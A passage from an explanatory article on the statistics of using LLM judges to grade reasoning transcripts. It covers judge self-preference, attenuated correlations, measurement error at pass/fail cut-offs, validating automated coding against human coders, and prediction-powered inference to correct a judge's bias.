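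They also checked whether each judge favoured its own traces by comparing its scores with the other judge's. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4 scored its own traces 0.038 points higher than Claude did, and Claude scored its own 0.006 points higher than GPT-5.4 did. Differences this small would matter only when comparing models with nearly equal scores. The comparison can't detect a preference that both judges share.

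### Relating reasoning quality to something else

An evaluator may want to know whether models that reason better also succeed more often, or deceive less. Random error makes such relations look weaker. It adds to the spread of the scores but not to the part that varies together with the other measure, so the correlation shrinks:

$$c_{\text{observed}} = c_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_x\,r_y}$$

Here $c$ is the correlation, and $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Suppose the true correlation between reasoning quality and success is 0.60. If one grader scores quality as reliably as a single Melbourne grader did (0.366), and the measure of success has a reliability of 0.90, the observed correlation will be about 0.60 × √(0.366 × 0.90) = 0.34. An experimenter would then need about 64 transcripts instead of 20 for an 80 percent chance of detecting the relation. Averaging three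 graders, with a reliability of 0.608, would raise the observed correlation to 0.44.

This effect, called attenuation, can be mistaken for a finding about the judge. In *Play Favorites* (2025), LLM judges' scores correlated better with human scores on qualities where people agreed more with one another, such as completeness and helpfulness. The paper concludes that the same qualities are hard for people and for models. That may be true, but noise in the human scores could produce the same pattern, as in the study of empathic conversations.

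Researchers can estimate a true correlation by dividing the observed one by $\sqrt{r_x r_y}$, where $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, but underestimating either reliability inflates the result. If a small sample put the grader's reliability at 0.20 instead of 0.366, the correction would turn an observed correlation of 0.34 into 0.81 instead of 0.60. The correction can also produce impossible values above 1. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares correlations between psychological scales in people and in language models, warns of this inflation and caps corrected values at 1.

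Systematic error can make unrelated things look related. Suppose reasoning quality is unrelated to success, but 20 percent of the variance in a judge's scores comes from a preference for long traces, and length correlates with success at 0.50. The scores will then correlate with success at √0.20 × 0.50 = 0.22. Correcting for attenuation would make this false relation look stronger.

In the chemistry study, the judges' design scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with how often the ten models identified the right mechanism, compared with 0.74 for the prediction scores. By the attenuation formula, a correlation of 0.92 requires the design scores to have a reliability of at least about 0.85. The models' average design scores must therefore measure something consistently, but it could be general ability or clear writing rather than experimental design.

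Kuroki and colleagues also tested whether raising the reasoning scores would raise accuracy. They told nine models to work through the reasoning steps explicitly, including the predictions. Prediction scores rose for all nine, but changes in accuracy ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points. Every 95 percent interval included zero, though the intervals were too wide to rule out a useful gain. An evaluator who looked only at the reasoning scores would have reported an improvement in all nine models.

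### Deciding whether a transcript passes

Averages don't help when each transcript needs its own decision. Since reliability is the share of variance that isn't error, the typical error in a single score, called the standard error of measurement, is

$$\text{SEM} = SD\,\sqrt{1 - \text{reliability}}$$

The table assumes that scores have a standard deviation of one point and that both quality and error are normally distributed. The third column is for a transcript whose real quality is half a point below the cut-off. The last column covers all transcripts, with the cut-off at the average.

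| Reliability | SEM in points | Scored above the cut-off when half a point below | All transcripts on the wrong side |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.366 | 0.80 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 16% | 17% |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 6% | 10% |

Even a reliability of 0.90, which most studies of reasoning would be glad to have, misplaces one transcript in ten.

Random error also inflates the number of transcripts that score above a high cut-off. If the cut-off is 1.5 points above the average, about 67 of every 1,000 transcripts will score above it. With a reliability of 0.75, only about 42 of the 1,000 have a real quality that high, and with a reliability of 0.366, only about seven do. Far more transcripts lie just below a high cut-off than above it, so random error moves more of them above it than below it. Grading more transcripts doesn't correct this. An evaluator who counts rare, extreme cases, such as seriously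 deceptive agents, should have someone regrade the flagged transcripts without seeing the first score.

A judge that scores half a point too high has the same effect as lowering the cut-off by half a point, and a correlation can't reveal this error. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations between judges and experts from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.69, and advises interpreting correlation and agreement separately.

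The SEM formula also requires the right kind of reliability. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines KR-20, a coefficient for how strongly the yes-or-no items in a checklist vary together. KR-20 was 0.522 for verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.523 for reference verdicts that contained no scoring errors. Putting 0.52 into the formula would give an error of 0.69 standard deviations even for the reference verdicts, because the coefficient mostly described the set of responses rather than the judge. To estimate grading error, an evaluator needs several scores for each transcript.

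### Does the conclusion survive a change of grader?

Economists who study conversation in experiments have a more direct test of whether coding errors matter. In 2026, Baranski, Cooper and Lee proposed that automated coding should differ from human coding no more than two human coders differ from each other, and that a study's conclusions should stay the same whichever coding the researchers use.

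Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, applied both. In their experiment, 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Most played against GPT-5.2 and the rest against one another. Players could chat in three of the four treatments. A program then used fixed text-matching rules to classify each speaker's messages, including any strategy they stated.

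The two authors independently coded 386 samples of one speaker's messages and settled their disagreements. They developed the program's rules on half of the conversations and tested them on the other half. On the stated strategy, the program matched the settled human label 87.4 percent of the time (kappa 0.76), while the two authors had matched each other 77.3 percent of the time (kappa 0.60). The program met the first criterion on ten of 13 kinds of label. Comparing the program with settled labels slightly favours it.

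One of the three failures was a rare category called belief prediction. The program agreed with the human label on 97.5 percent of cases and the two people agreed on 98.5 percent, but both kappas were about −0.01, no better than chance. Anwar and Georgalos rightly decline to interpret this category. They also found that the program had missed six of 18 statements threatening permanent punishment, so they treat its count of these threats as a minimum.

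For the second criterion, they repeated their main analyses on the 386 samples with each coding:

| Finding | Human coding | Program |
|---|---:|---:|
| Statements that contain a rule for playing | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| Stated rules that the speaker then followed | 91.9% | 90.8% |
| Promises to cooperate kept, when the partner had cooperated or play was just starting | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Threats carried out after the partner defected | 60.9% | 47.4% |

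The first three hardly change. The fourth moves by 13 points, but this comparison, 14 of 23 threats against nine of 19, is too small to show whether the coding matters. The program's codes were also more weakly related to later cooperation for two of four kinds of statement, and one of those relations was no longer significant at the 5 percent level. Random coding errors would weaken the relations, but so would other differences between the codings.

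The threats also show that these criteria can miss when a conclusion is about the wrong speaker, even if both codings are perfect. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that participants carry out their threats only about half the time, based on 108 threats in the treatment with chat before every round. But the published shares imply that GPT-5.2 made about 544 of the 558 threats in that treatment and people made only 14, so the finding is mostly about the chatbot.

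### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

An evaluator who can't remove a judge's bias can sometimes measure it and subtract it. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores a large set of transcripts, and people also score a small one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate for a pass rate as

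$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

where $\hat p$ is the judge's pass rate on the large set, $m$ is the number of transcripts in the small set, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are the judge's and the human verdicts on transcript *j*, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Suppose an automated judge passes 70 percent of 2,000 transcripts. On another 100 transcripts, it passes 72 and human graders pass 60, so its pass rate is 12 points too high. The corrected estimate is 70 − 12 = 58 percent.

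The precision depends mainly on how often the judge and the people disagree. If the judge wrongly passed 15 of the 100 and wrongly failed three, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{2000} + \frac{0.18 - 0.12^2}{100}} = 0.042$$

or 4.2 percentage points. The 100 human verdicts alone would have given 4.9. The judge's 2,000 verdicts are therefore worth about 36 extra human ones. If the judge had wrongly passed only five and wrongly failed one, they would be worth about 240. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that each further transcript the judge scores makes the estimate more precise without adding bias. That is correct, but in the first example even a million more would only lower the standard error from 4.2 to 4.1 points.

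If the judge is bad enough, the corrected estimate is less precise than an estimate from the human verdicts alone. A refinement called PPI++ prevents this in large samples by giving the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how much they help.

The method's guarantee holds only if the human-scored transcripts are a random sample of the same kind as the rest, and not, for instance, the ones on which judges disagreed. Any mistakes in the human verdicts will carry over into the corrected results. The method also needs enough of these verdicts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that it can do worse than ordinary statistics with very few, and the paper's software requires at least 15. In the paper's simulations, tests on uncorrected judge scores showed differences that didn't exist, while corrected tests kept such false positives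 at the intended rate.

When evaluators rank models, they need a human-graded sample for each model, because a judge's bias can differ between models. The correction also adjusts only the overall pass rate. It lowers the rate from 70 to 58 percent without showing which transcripts should have failed.

### What a study should report

The earlier checklist for agreement coefficients covers how to describe the graders' agreement. A reader also needs to know how their disagreement affects the finding.

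Researchers who rank models should report the number of transcripts per model and an uncertainty interval for each difference they interpret. They should also use human scores to estimate the judge's average error for each model. A correlation across models is a useful addition, but they should report it with the spread of the models' scores, since a few very weak or very strong models can make the correlation high.

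A study that correlates reasoning quality with another variable should first report the uncorrected correlation, along with the reliability of both measures and their uncertainty intervals. It can also report the correlation corrected for unreliability. The study should check whether length, style or knowledge of the outcome could have affected the scores, and repeat the analysis with human scores on a subset large enough to change the answer.

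If a score decides what happens to a transcript, readers need the standard error of measurement in points and a table comparing the judge's pass/fail decisions with those of human graders. They also need to know how many transcripts scored within one standard error of the cut-off, because a second grader could easily reverse those decisions.
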